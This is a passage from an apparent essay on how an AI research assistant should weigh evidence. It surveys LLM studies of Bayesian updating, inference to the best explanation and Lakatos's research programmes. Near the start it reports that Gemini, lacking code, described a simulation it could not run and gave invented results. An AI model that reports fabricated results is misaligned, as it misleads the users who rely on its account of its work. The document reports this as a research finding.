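| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Without code, Gemini described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results. When the researchers forbade simulation, it reasoned from each protein's average properties and ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. This was the worst of the three answers because no later evidence can raise a credence of zero. Its divergence was about 4.9, compared with 1.1 for the invented simulation. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and the divergence was almost zero.

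The same pattern held in the full test, where Gemini with code matched the Bayesian program. Only one model took this test, but Google has since replaced it with stronger ones, so the result is more likely to understate than overstate what current models can do. Not every model invents a simulation, since Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer instead.

A scaffold called BED-LLM asks the model only how probable an answer is for a single animal and does the rest of the calculation outside the model. Filbry and colleagues found that three reasoning models from 2026 played 20 Questions about equally well with or without the scaffold.

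### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a measure that needs no correct answer. They took the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text. Suppose a model finds "I prefer reading social observers" four times more probable after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" than after the same sentence about William Shakespeare. Reading the preference first should then multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four. If the odds only double, the expected update is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the observed one is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two across many such comparisons:

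$$\text{BCC} = \text{Corr}\left(\ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)},\;\; \ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the evidence, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the rival claims.

Across 6,460 comparisons, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it generally rose with model size. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score of 1. Imran and colleagues list ten models, which moved only 30% to 48% as far as expected. They suspect that this is partly because their evidence phrases were much less probable than the names. They tested only small models without any training as assistants.

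Later studies suggest that size alone doesn't make models update as Bayes' rule requires. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones used accumulating evidence better, but that their updates only occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' credences with those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods, and found that the models were not consistently Bayesian.

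### Conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Models seem to handle evidence best when it supports the right answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. Good evidence made both models more confident and more accurate. Irrelevant evidence should have changed nothing, but it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. Misleading evidence had inconsistent effects. On arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while the model's accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

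This last result may be consistent with Bayes' rule. The models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and misleading evidence can change the answer. A Bayesian who trusted the evidence would also become confident in the wrong answer. The drop after irrelevant evidence is harder to defend, and it matters for research assistants because web searches return many irrelevant pages. But both models are now old, and they answered without reasoning at length.

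### Drift and decay

A Bayesian assistant can't expect to become more confident, because if it knew its credence would be higher tomorrow, it should raise it today. Repeating a question gives a model no new information, so its average credences shouldn't shift. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in context. The probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few independently generated answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning. Coherence requires that the probabilities settle, but a model can still settle on credences that contradict one another.

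Models can also update less coherently on real evidence as an interaction gets longer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play games that required inferring something hidden, such as which of two strategies an opponent was using. They trained simple probes to read the models' credences from their internal activity and calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient during play. The coefficient fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of the simplest game, and by the third turn in poker and a word game. In the simplest game, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later too small. Early on, the credences that models stated in words were less Bayesian than their internal ones. An assistant that reads trial reports one after another may therefore give the last few too little weight, although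 the models tested are all more than a year old.

The form of the evidence matters too. *Same Answer, Different Future*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments in which nine open-weight models reached the same prediction in different ways, such as by seeing individual outcomes or reading a summary of them. All then received the same sixteen new observations, and how much their predictions changed depended on how they had reached the first one. The paper reports that in models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, a statement standing for 64 observations could count five times as much as the record of those observations. The largest models did no better than the smallest. An assistant that has read only a study's abstract may therefore change its probabilities less in response to new data than one that has read the full results.

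### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to update their probabilities. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. To do well, it must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applies Bayes' rule to all 624 possible users picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the untrained models barely improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that these models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

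Qiu and colleagues then trained three models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the right flight. In the other, it gave the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Accuracy after five rounds: untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
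| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the wrong guesses worked better than training on the right answers. This makes sense because nobody could know the right answer in the first round, so a model that learns to produce it learns nothing about what the evidence supports. The training also carried over to recommending hotels and shopping for real products, where an exact Bayesian solution is hard to write down.

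In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of the trained models. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. Using probes, they found that the Bayesian-trained model also had more accurate credences about the user's preferences in its middle layers. Transplanting these credences into the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained model, so the other model's credences were less accurate and it also used credences less well.

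### Where the likelihoods come from

In ProteinWorld, the model can look up how probable each result is for each protein, and one of the eight proteins is always the answer. A research assistant has neither advantage. To update on a trial of the blood-pressure drug, it has to estimate how probable a positive result would be if the drug did nothing, which depends on the memory test, the number of patients and whether the sponsor publishes failed trials. It also has to think of the explanations to compare. 20 Questions is closer to this, because the model proposes the animals and estimates the likelihoods itself, but a model can score well on consistency there even if its estimates are wrong.

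*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses 96,000 cases built from real biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells, and the evidence is up to 16 results on related drugs, genes and cells. The cases include no likelihoods, so the model has to judge how much each result matters.

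Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would rate the true one higher about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But their probabilities were no more accurate, by average squared error, than answering 50% every time. The probabilities were too low overall, partly because half the hypotheses in the test were true, which the models had no reason to expect. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

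The models' updates were also too large. A bad starting credence can't explain this, because Igoe and colleagues measured the change in odds separately from it. The worst case was an untrained Qwen3 model answering at once, whose updates were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. Such a model would multiply the odds by about 200 when the evidence justified only doubling them. Imran and colleagues found that models update too little, but they compared each update with the model's own likelihoods, whereas Igoe and colleagues compared it with what turned out to be true. A model could make both errors at once by greatly overestimating the strength of the evidence and then updating less than its own estimate implies.

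Training also helped. Igoe and colleagues created Ibis0 by rewarding a Qwen3 model for accurate probabilities. One version updated by nearly the correct amount. Another made the most accurate forecasts of any model they tested, yet its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been, so good forecasts don't guarantee correct updating. When they trained that version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't, which suggests that knowing which evidence matters requires knowledge of the field.

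Asking a model for its likelihoods, to get around the problem of evidence it already knows, can also change its other answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment on judgements about people's occupations in which models gave different priors and posteriors when asked for likelihoods first, while the order of the questions made no such difference to people's answers. A scaffold could reduce this effect by asking for each quantity in a separate chat, but the Oxford results suggest that the answers would then often be inconsistent with each other.

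Igoe and colleagues also had models choose which experiment to look at next. When they asked the models directly, the best model's first pick yielded 0.062 bits of information, compared with 0.023 for a random pick, and Ibis0 did no better than the others. But when a program used Ibis0's credences to calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be, the first pick yielded 0.155 bits, about two and a half times the best model's own result.

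## Should an assistant believe the best explanation it can find?

In open research, language models are bad at estimating the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires, so a designer might look for a rule that doesn't use them. Under inference to the best explanation, an assistant lists hypotheses that would explain the evidence and believes the one that would explain it best. But the assistant can only choose among explanations that someone has thought of, and an explanation can be satisfying without being true.

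### From suspicion to belief

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces his scheme, in which someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true.

Peirce thought that explaining the evidence gives us reason only to suspect a hypothesis is true, whereas Gilbert Harman's version lets us believe it after comparing it with rival hypotheses. Harman thought the comparison depends on simplicity, plausibility and how much a hypothesis explains, but he didn't say how to weigh these against one another.

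Peter Lipton, a philosopher at Cambridge, split inference to the best explanation into two stages, thinking of candidates and choosing among them. He also pointed out that "best" can mean either "likeliest", the most probable, or "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely, as when someone says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, which is very likely true but explains almost nothing. It can also be lovely without being likely, as when a conspiracy theory ties together dozens of odd facts but is almost certainly false.

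If "best" means likeliest, the rule is to believe the most probable explanation, which doesn't help an assistant find it. If "best" means loveliest, Peter Lipton's term for the explanation that would provide the most understanding if true, the rule offers a method, but we need a reason to expect the truth to be lovely. Lipton called this worry Voltaire's objection, after Voltaire's satire on the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. He thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that it is a fairly good guide.

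### What the assistant would assert

The assistant should assert the best available explanation if it is good enough in its own right and clearly better than its rivals, and it should name those rivals. Both conditions are needed because the best available explanation may still be poor, or may be good but only slightly better than a rival. If a rival is close, the assistant should hedge. If no explanation is good enough, it should withhold judgement.

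In the invented case of the blood-pressure drug, two trials found a benefit for memory and two found none. Suppose that the two successful trials enrolled people with high blood pressure and the other two enrolled people without it. The assistant might consider three explanations:

- The drug does nothing, and two trials were lucky.
- The drug helps everyone, and two trials missed the effect.
- The drug protects memory by lowering high blood pressure, so it helps only people who have it.

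The third explanation is the loveliest, because it explains both why the trials disagree and how the drug works. It also fits the results best. Using the earlier figures (an effective drug passes a trial 80% of the time and a useless one 5%), the four results are about 23 times as probable under it as under the second explanation, and 256 times as probable as under the first. The Bayesian assistant that compared only "works" with "does nothing" never considered it. Asking why the trials disagree adds a hypothesis to the list, which Bayes' rule alone can't do.

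The assistant should still hedge. Trials differ in many ways, such as dose, age and country, so an assistant that looks for a difference after seeing the results will usually find one. It could answer that the drug probably helps people with high blood pressure, that the main rival explanation is that the other two trials missed an effect, and that a larger trial in people with normal blood pressure would help to decide between the two explanations.

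### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Ranking explanations shows which of them is best, but to believe that one, we must also assume that the true explanation is probably among them. It was not among those available to the astronomer puzzled by Mercury's orbit in 1880.

Lipton replied that scientists can't rank theories reliably unless the background theories they rely on are mostly true. Those background theories won earlier rankings, so the candidates in those rankings must have included some true theories. This is a reasonable defence of a mature science, provided that its scientists do rank theories reliably, which van Fraassen granted only for the sake of argument. The defence is weaker for a new question, where the background theories give little guidance on which candidates to consider.

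Researchers can measure how often a language model leaves the true answer out of its suggestions. Salimi and colleagues tested models on simulated patients from the DDXPlus dataset. When GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, ranked diseases from a list it was given, it put the right one in its top three for 98.7% of patients. When it had to think of the diseases itself, its three suggestions included the right one for only 63.0%, so for more than a third of patients, even the best of its suggestions would have been wrong. Strict matching of disease names may account for some of the misses, but the gap is large.

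An assistant can reduce the damage by claiming only that an explanation is the best of those it considered, much as a Bayesian assistant does by reporting odds.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen's other objection is a dilemma. If explanatory quality adds nothing to the credence Bayes' rule already gives a hypothesis, inference to the best explanation is redundant. If it does add something, the assistant violates Bayes' rule and is open to a Dutch book.

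The philosopher Igor Douven accepts that it adds something. His rule first multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, as Bayes' rule does. It then adds a bonus to the best explanation and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H_i) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i) + f(H_i, E)}{\sum_j \left[P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j) + f(H_j, E)\right]}$$

Here $f$ is a fixed bonus $c$ for the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far, and zero for the others. If several hypotheses tie for best, they share the bonus.

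Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 80% of the time, and the two hypotheses start with equal credences. It lands heads once. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its probability of heads gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, so Bayes' rule gives the 80% hypothesis a credence of $0.40/0.65 \approx 0.615$. That hypothesis also explains the toss better. If we add a bonus of 0.1 to its product for this, its credence becomes $0.50/0.75 \approx 0.667$.

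A drawback of the bonus is that an assistant that reads evidence piece by piece can reach different credences depending on the order. After one head and one tail, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.61 that the coin is fair, whichever came first. Douven's rule gives 0.67 if the head came first and 0.73 if the tail did. Two assistants could therefore disagree after reading the same two trial reports in a different order.

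Douven has suggested avoiding the Dutch book by choosing different priors, so that Bayes' rule itself produces the boosted credences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that such priors misstate the chances. In the coin example, an assistant that assigned the 80% coin the right chance of heads would have to expect a fair coin to land heads only 36% of the time.

### Is the bonus worth having?

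Douven defends the rule mainly with simulations. In one set, a simulated reasoner had to identify a coin's chance of heads from eleven possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It saw 500 tosses, one at a time, and counted as asserting a value once its credence in that value passed 0.9. Reasoners who used the bonus usually reached the right answer sooner than Bayesians but made more errors. Douven argues that speed can be worth the errors, for example to a researcher who wants to announce a treatment before a competitor does.

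Pettigrew answers that Douven's measure of speed also favours terrible rules. One such rule is to wait for ten tosses, become certain of whichever hypothesis matches them exactly, and never revise that belief. Anyone who follows it and ends up right is right by the tenth toss, so the rule wins on speed.

In another simulation, Douven compared the accuracy of the two rules after up to 1,000 observations. The bonus rule was more accurate in most runs, but only slightly, while Bayes' rule was much more accurate in the runs where it did better. Pettigrew compares preferring the bonus rule to prescribing a drug that helps two patients in three a little and does terrible harm to the third. He also relies on a theorem that for any prior combined with a non-Bayesian plan for updating, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule is more accurate in total, however the world turns out.

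For an assistant that can state its priors and likelihoods, the theorem is a strong argument against the bonus. The simulations also provide little evidence about explanation, because no coin bias is simpler or broader than another. The bonus goes to the hypothesis that fits the tosses best, and Bayes' rule already accounts for fit. A designer who wants faster answers could keep Bayes' rule and lower the credence the assistant needs before it asserts a hypothesis.

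*An evaluation of probabilistic approaches to inference to the best explanation* (2018) uses simulations to compare rules that pick an explanation instead of adding a bonus. The rules measure explanatory quality in different ways, and some did very well in a wide range of cases. The results stayed much the same, or improved, when the reasoner kept only the two hypotheses with the highest priors. A short list may therefore be enough for an assistant, if its priors are good enough that the list includes the true hypothesis.

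### When the evidence is doubtful

An assistant also has to decide what to do with evidence it doesn't fully trust, such as a trial with a suspect memory test. Dellsén and Trpin's *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence* compares three rules. The basic rule is to treat all the evidence alike. The filtered rule is to ignore doubtful evidence. The robust rule is to find the best explanation for each set of evidence that results from including or leaving out the doubtful items, and to assert only what all these explanations have in common.

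In one example, a coin is two-headed, fair or two-tailed. The reasoner is sure it saw several heads but thinks it may also have glimpsed some tails. It concludes that the coin is fair under the basic rule, two-headed under the filtered rule, and either fair or two-headed under the robust rule.

Dellsén and Trpin simulated 780 combinations of settings, varying the number of tosses, the number of hypotheses, the cut-off for doubtful evidence and the penalty for errors. A true conclusion earned points in proportion to how many false hypotheses it ruled out, so vague conclusions alone couldn't give the robust rule a high score. With ten tosses, seven possible biases and equal rewards and penalties, the robust rule scored best. It did especially well when evidence was scarce, there were many hypotheses and errors were heavily penalized. The bolder rules often did better with only three hypotheses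 or no penalty for errors.

These results support hedging on hard questions with high stakes. They don't address the bad-lot problem, because the list always contained the true explanation, and they don't test simplicity, because "best" again meant the closest fit. Applying the robust rule to ten doubtful studies means checking 1,024 combinations, which would be tedious for a person but manageable for a scaffold.

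### Explanation as a source of priors and likelihoods

Many philosophers, including Lipton, avoid van Fraassen's dilemma by keeping Bayes' rule and using explanations to supply its inputs. Suppose a patient has two rare symptoms. One mutation could cause both, or two unrelated mutations could cause one each. Both hypotheses predict the symptoms, so the likelihoods are equal and only the priors differ. If each mutation occurs independently in one person in a thousand, the simpler explanation has a prior a thousand times higher because it requires only one mutation, so Bayes' rule favors it.

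Explanations can also help an assistant estimate likelihoods. If the drug protects memory by lowering high blood pressure, the assistant can predict, before looking at the results, which trials should succeed. On this view, thinking about explanations helps reasoners who can't calculate every probability, such as current language models.

Explanatory quality is a limited guide to what an assistant should believe. A theory with wider scope is often a better explanation, but an assistant can coherently favour it only over rivals that are incompatible with it. The same restriction applies to favouring shorter theories.

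### Scoring explanations by their virtues

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) describe an early attempt to automate this kind of judgement in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all long out of date, everyday questions about causes and effects, each with two possible answers. The model wrote an explanation for each answer as a chain of if-then steps, and a separate program scored the explanations and picked the answer whose explanation scored higher. They tested each model on two collections of questions, for six tests in total.

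| What the choice was based on | Accuracy across the six tests |
|---|---|
| Whether the steps logically lead to the answer | 51–55% |
| Fewer steps in the proof | 53–67% |
| Fewer new concepts | 57–67% |
| How well each "then" follows from its "if" | 56–66% |
| Less hedging in the wording | 56–70% |
| All of these together | 70–77% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 43–63% |
| People | 90–100% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Simplicity gave some indication of which answer was right, but logical validity gave almost none, because the models could build a valid argument for the wrong answer nearly as easily as for the right one. A research assistant that accepts an explanation because its logic is valid has therefore learned very little about whether it is true. The models tended to write less confidently when defending a wrong answer, so hedging also helped, although it isn't an explanatory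 virtue.

### Do models follow Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) used hierarchies of invented concepts to test whether models follow this principle. A model might read that certain creatures are wumpuses and that each of them is cute, and it has to infer the missing general fact that all wumpuses are cute. The invented names stop it from relying on what it knows about animals.

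Sun and Saparov checked whether a model's hypotheses explained all the observations, and whether they matched the simplest set that does. They also scored simplicity by taking the average number of times each of the model's hypotheses is used in explaining the observations and dividing it by the same average for the simplest set. Suppose the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used to explain three observations, so its average is three. A model that offers five hypotheses and uses them ten times in all has an average of two, so its score is 2/3.

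With one missing fact and the smallest trees, models succeeded more than 80% of the time. With several missing facts, adding one level to the tree lowered the success rate of every model except GPT-4o from above 80% to below 50%. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did much better. On smaller trees, their hypotheses nearly always explained the observations but matched the simplest set noticeably less often. Common mistakes included repeating an observation as if it were a hypothesis and listing narrow facts where one general fact would do. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on such problems raised its rate of exact matches by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, with the smallest gain on the largest trees.

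These models often fail to find the most unifying explanation, but that isn't always a fault. In one of Sun and Saparov's examples, the simplest set includes "all rodents are mammals", and a model loses points for answering "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" instead. Given that rats and squirrels are rodents, the general statement implies both narrow ones, so it can't be more probable than they are. The general statement is the right answer because the researchers built it into their invented world, so the test measures whether models find lovely explanations in worlds where those explanations are true.

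### Can models think of enough explanations?

*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to Peirce's idea of abduction on the grounds that nobody has said clearly enough what "best" means. Its framework evaluates hypotheses without comparing them to a single official answer, by checking whether each one fits the observations, how many new cases it makes predictions about, and whether the model's hypotheses differ in their predictions.

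In one example, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The rule could be "reverse the digits" or "always answer 1". Both fit, but for the input 25 the first rule gives 52 and the second gives 1. An assistant that offers both rules has also found an experiment, testing 25, that would decide between them.

Nine models worked on 1,500 puzzles, each with one to four observations, and wrote their hypotheses as short programs. They kept proposing hypotheses until three had failed, by not running, contradicting an observation or largely repeating an earlier idea. Of the 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 (35%) fitted the observations. Larger models didn't reliably produce more varied ideas. He et al. estimate that ordinary benchmarks mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong because they differ from the official answer. "Plausible" is too strong a word here, since many strange rules fit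 one or two observations.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason abductively, because they produce plausible explanations from patterns in human writing without checking them against the world. They make an exception for models connected to other systems, which includes a research assistant. In GEAR, the check is running the program, and more than half of the models' proposals failed it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to trust an explanation from a model without tools, but a weaker reason not to trust one from a scaffold that tests each candidate.

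### Rewarding explanatory virtues in training

He and colleagues also used their scores to train three small models, showing them pairs of hypotheses and rewarding the better one. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most. With three guesses at each new puzzle, its success rate rose from 0.4% to 6.5%. Much of this probably came from learning to write in the required format, which it did 15% of the time before training and 97% afterwards. The share of its hypotheses that fitted the observations rose only from 0.2% to 2%.

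Salimi and colleagues note that most training for abduction teaches models to imitate reference answers, and that the few systems trained by reward mainly work on databases of linked facts. They propose first rewarding hypotheses that account for the observations, then adding rewards for coherence, simplicity, variety and successful predictions about new cases.

Rewarding simplicity or coherence is riskier than rewarding successful predictions about data the model hasn't seen, because those predictions are harder to fake. A model can make an explanation look simple by leaving out an inconvenient fact, or coherent by inventing a step, and the 2024 results show how easily models construct valid arguments for false answers. A designer could reduce the risk by rewarding simplicity only among hypotheses that have already passed a test on new data.

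### Do models prefer lovely explanations to likely ones?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues more broadly that training favours loveliness over likeliness, because developers train language models to produce text that people find compelling. If this is right, an assistant that asserts the best explanation will persuade people most in the cases where it is least reliable.

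In one of his related experiments, a model tried to speed up computer programs by changing how a compiler translated them, and explained each change. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, its explanation was that the change would reduce misses in the processor's memory cache. The program ran about 1% faster, but the miss rate hardly changed. When the model instead adjusted the settings for training a neural network, 60% of its changes helped, but 90% of its explanations matched the measurements.

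The compiler results show that a coherent explanation can be wrong even when the action it recommends works. They don't show that training on human approval is the cause, because Chacón Sartori didn't compare models with and without such training or measure how lovely the explanations were. The 90% figure also counts against a general preference for loveliness, because the model usually described the relevant quantities correctly when it could see them directly. So do Sun and Saparov's results, since a model that favoured loveliness should be good at finding unifying hypotheses. People also don't always ignore truth when they approve of an explanation. The scientists who rated hypotheses for Bao and colleagues gave more weight to probability than to novelty.

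A direct test would use solved cases in which people who don't know the answer find a false explanation more satisfying than the true one. Researchers would train two copies of a model on these cases, one for human approval and the other for correct answers. If the first copy chose the satisfying but false explanations more often than the original model did, and the second didn't, that would be good evidence that training for approval causes the problem. If both copies changed in the same direction, approval wouldn't be the cause.

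## Can an assistant judge a theory by its record over time, as Lakatos proposed?

A satisfying explanation of known facts can be false, so a designer might prefer to judge a theory by what it has correctly predicted. Imre Lakatos made this the main test of a theory and applied it over years or decades. An assistant that followed him would tolerate failed predictions, as scientists often do, but it would need a dated record of each theory's predictions.

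### The core and the belt

Lakatos thought scientists should judge series of theories instead of single ones. The theories in a series share a hard core, a few claims that their supporters refuse to give up. In Newtonian astronomy, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. There is also a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the masses of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light.

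Each programme also has two sets of working rules. The negative heuristic forbids researchers to blame the core when a prediction fails, so they must change the belt. The positive heuristic suggests how to change it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives Newton's work as an example. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. He then let the sun and planet circle their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them all a size, and let the planets pull on one another. He knew the early models were false and knew roughly what would replace them, so he learned little when they did not match observations.

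A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts something the old one didn't. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos required theoretical progress at every step but empirical progress only "intermittently". A programme that meets both conditions is progressing. If its changes predict nothing new, or its new predictions keep failing, it is degenerating.

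In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) points out that when Newton published his theory, astronomers already knew it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. He concludes that every theory is "born refuted", so anomalies can't separate bad theories from good ones. Newton's theory was good because it also led to new facts. Edmond Halley used it to calculate, from a short stretch of a comet's path, when the comet would return, and it did.

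### Neptune and Vulcan

The searches for Neptune and Vulcan show how these conditions apply. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where a planet disturbing Uranus should be, and Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, found Neptune less than a degree from there on the first night he looked. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that something unseen, closer to the sun, was disturbing Mercury. Astronomers looked for it, under the name Vulcan, for decades, including during eclipses, and never confirmed a sighting.

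The Neptune and Vulcan proposals both kept Newton's laws, added an unseen body and predicted where it would be found. Both were therefore theoretically progressive, but only the Neptune proposal was empirically progressive. An assistant in 1860 could not have told from their form which would succeed. Popper's rule also allowed both, since both were testable. Lakatos adds that when the search fails, scientists should count the failure against the programme's record but keep its core for now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought astronomers were right not to abandon Newton over Mercury, even though Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

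### What the assistant would assert

The assistant would report whether a research programme is progressing or degenerating and list the predictions behind that judgment. It would record a single anomaly as an open problem, not a refutation. It would call a theory superseded only when a rival had explained the theory's successes and correctly predicted something more.

An assistant asked about Newton's theory of gravity in 1900 could have answered that the theory had a long record of successful new predictions, that Mercury's orbit had been a problem since 1859, that the search for Vulcan had failed, and that no rival did better. All of this was true, and it would still have been a fair account of the evidence available in 1900 after general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

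The rule can also be applied to a smaller question, such as the invented blood-pressure drug. Suppose the core claim is that high blood pressure damages memory. After two trials fail in people with normal blood pressure, supporters add that the drug helps only people whose pressure is high. This addition only fits results they already had. It becomes theoretically progressive if they also predict that other drugs that lower blood pressure by the same amount will slow memory loss, and empirically progressive if a trial confirms the prediction. If they instead blame the dose after one failed trial, the memory test after the next and the patients after a third, with no new success in between, the assistant should report that the programme is degenerating.

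A patient can't learn from either verdict how likely the drug is to work. Lakatos complained that Popper had given no reason to expect well-corroborated theories to be closer to the truth, and he wanted Popper to add a principle linking the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's own account also lacks such a principle. A designer who wants the assistant to infer "probably true" from "progressing" must supply one.

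### A Bayesian reason to tolerate an anomaly

Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that a Bayesian can also keep a theory after a failed prediction. His example is the moon, which seemed to be gradually speeding up. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace appeared to derive this from Newton's theory, but John Couch Adams later found an error in his calculation, so the same observations now conflicted with the theory. Astronomers remained almost as confident in Newton's theory and instead gave up the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

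Call the theory $T$ and the auxiliary assumption $A$. Dorling gave $T$ a prior of 0.9 and $A$ a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. The two together rule out the anomaly. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the anomaly, then dividing by the total of 0.02006, gives the posteriors:

| Case | Prior | Probability of the anomaly | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ and $A$ both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
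| Only $T$ true | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Only $A$ true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither true | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The credence in the theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the credence in the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains where the likelihoods come from. If some neglected effect is disturbing the moon, the chance that it has the observed direction and size is perhaps 0.05. If nothing is disturbing the moon, a rival to Newton's theory must produce the effect. Dorling guessed that only about one in fifty of the rivals, weighted by their plausibility, would produce such an effect at all. Multiplying that by the same 0.05 gives a likelihood of 0.001.

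Dorling shows that the failure of a theory's rivals matters more to its survival than its higher starting credence. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption drops to 0.067. But if the original priors are kept and the theory's rivals predict the anomaly exactly, raising its probability under them from 0.001 to 1, the theory falls to 0.225 and the auxiliary assumption rises to 0.75. This fits Lakatos's view that an anomaly defeats a theory only when a better theory explains it, which is roughly what happened to Newton's theory when Einstein explained Mercury's orbit.

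Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, replies that the calculation only describes a verdict scientists have already reached. If someone swaps all the numbers for $T$ and $A$, both priors and likelihoods, they will blame the theory just as confidently, and Bayes' theorem gives no way to tell which person is right. She also objects to the figure of 0.003. Astronomers who find an anomaly have a reason not to condemn the theory until they have ruled out a fault in the auxiliary assumption. But to conclude that the assumption is false, they need a severe test of it, such as independent evidence that the tides slow the earth's rotation. Until then, they should withhold judgement on which is at fault.

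The case of Mercury supports Mayo's second point. An astronomer who used Dorling's numbers in 1880 would have been 99.7% sure that something unseen was disturbing the planet. The error would have come from the 0.001, which left out general relativity because nobody had thought of it yet. Hartmann, himself a Bayesian, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. An assistant can still use the calculation to show a researcher which assumptions protect a theory, as long as it displays the numbers and recommends a test of the auxiliary assumption.

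### When to give up

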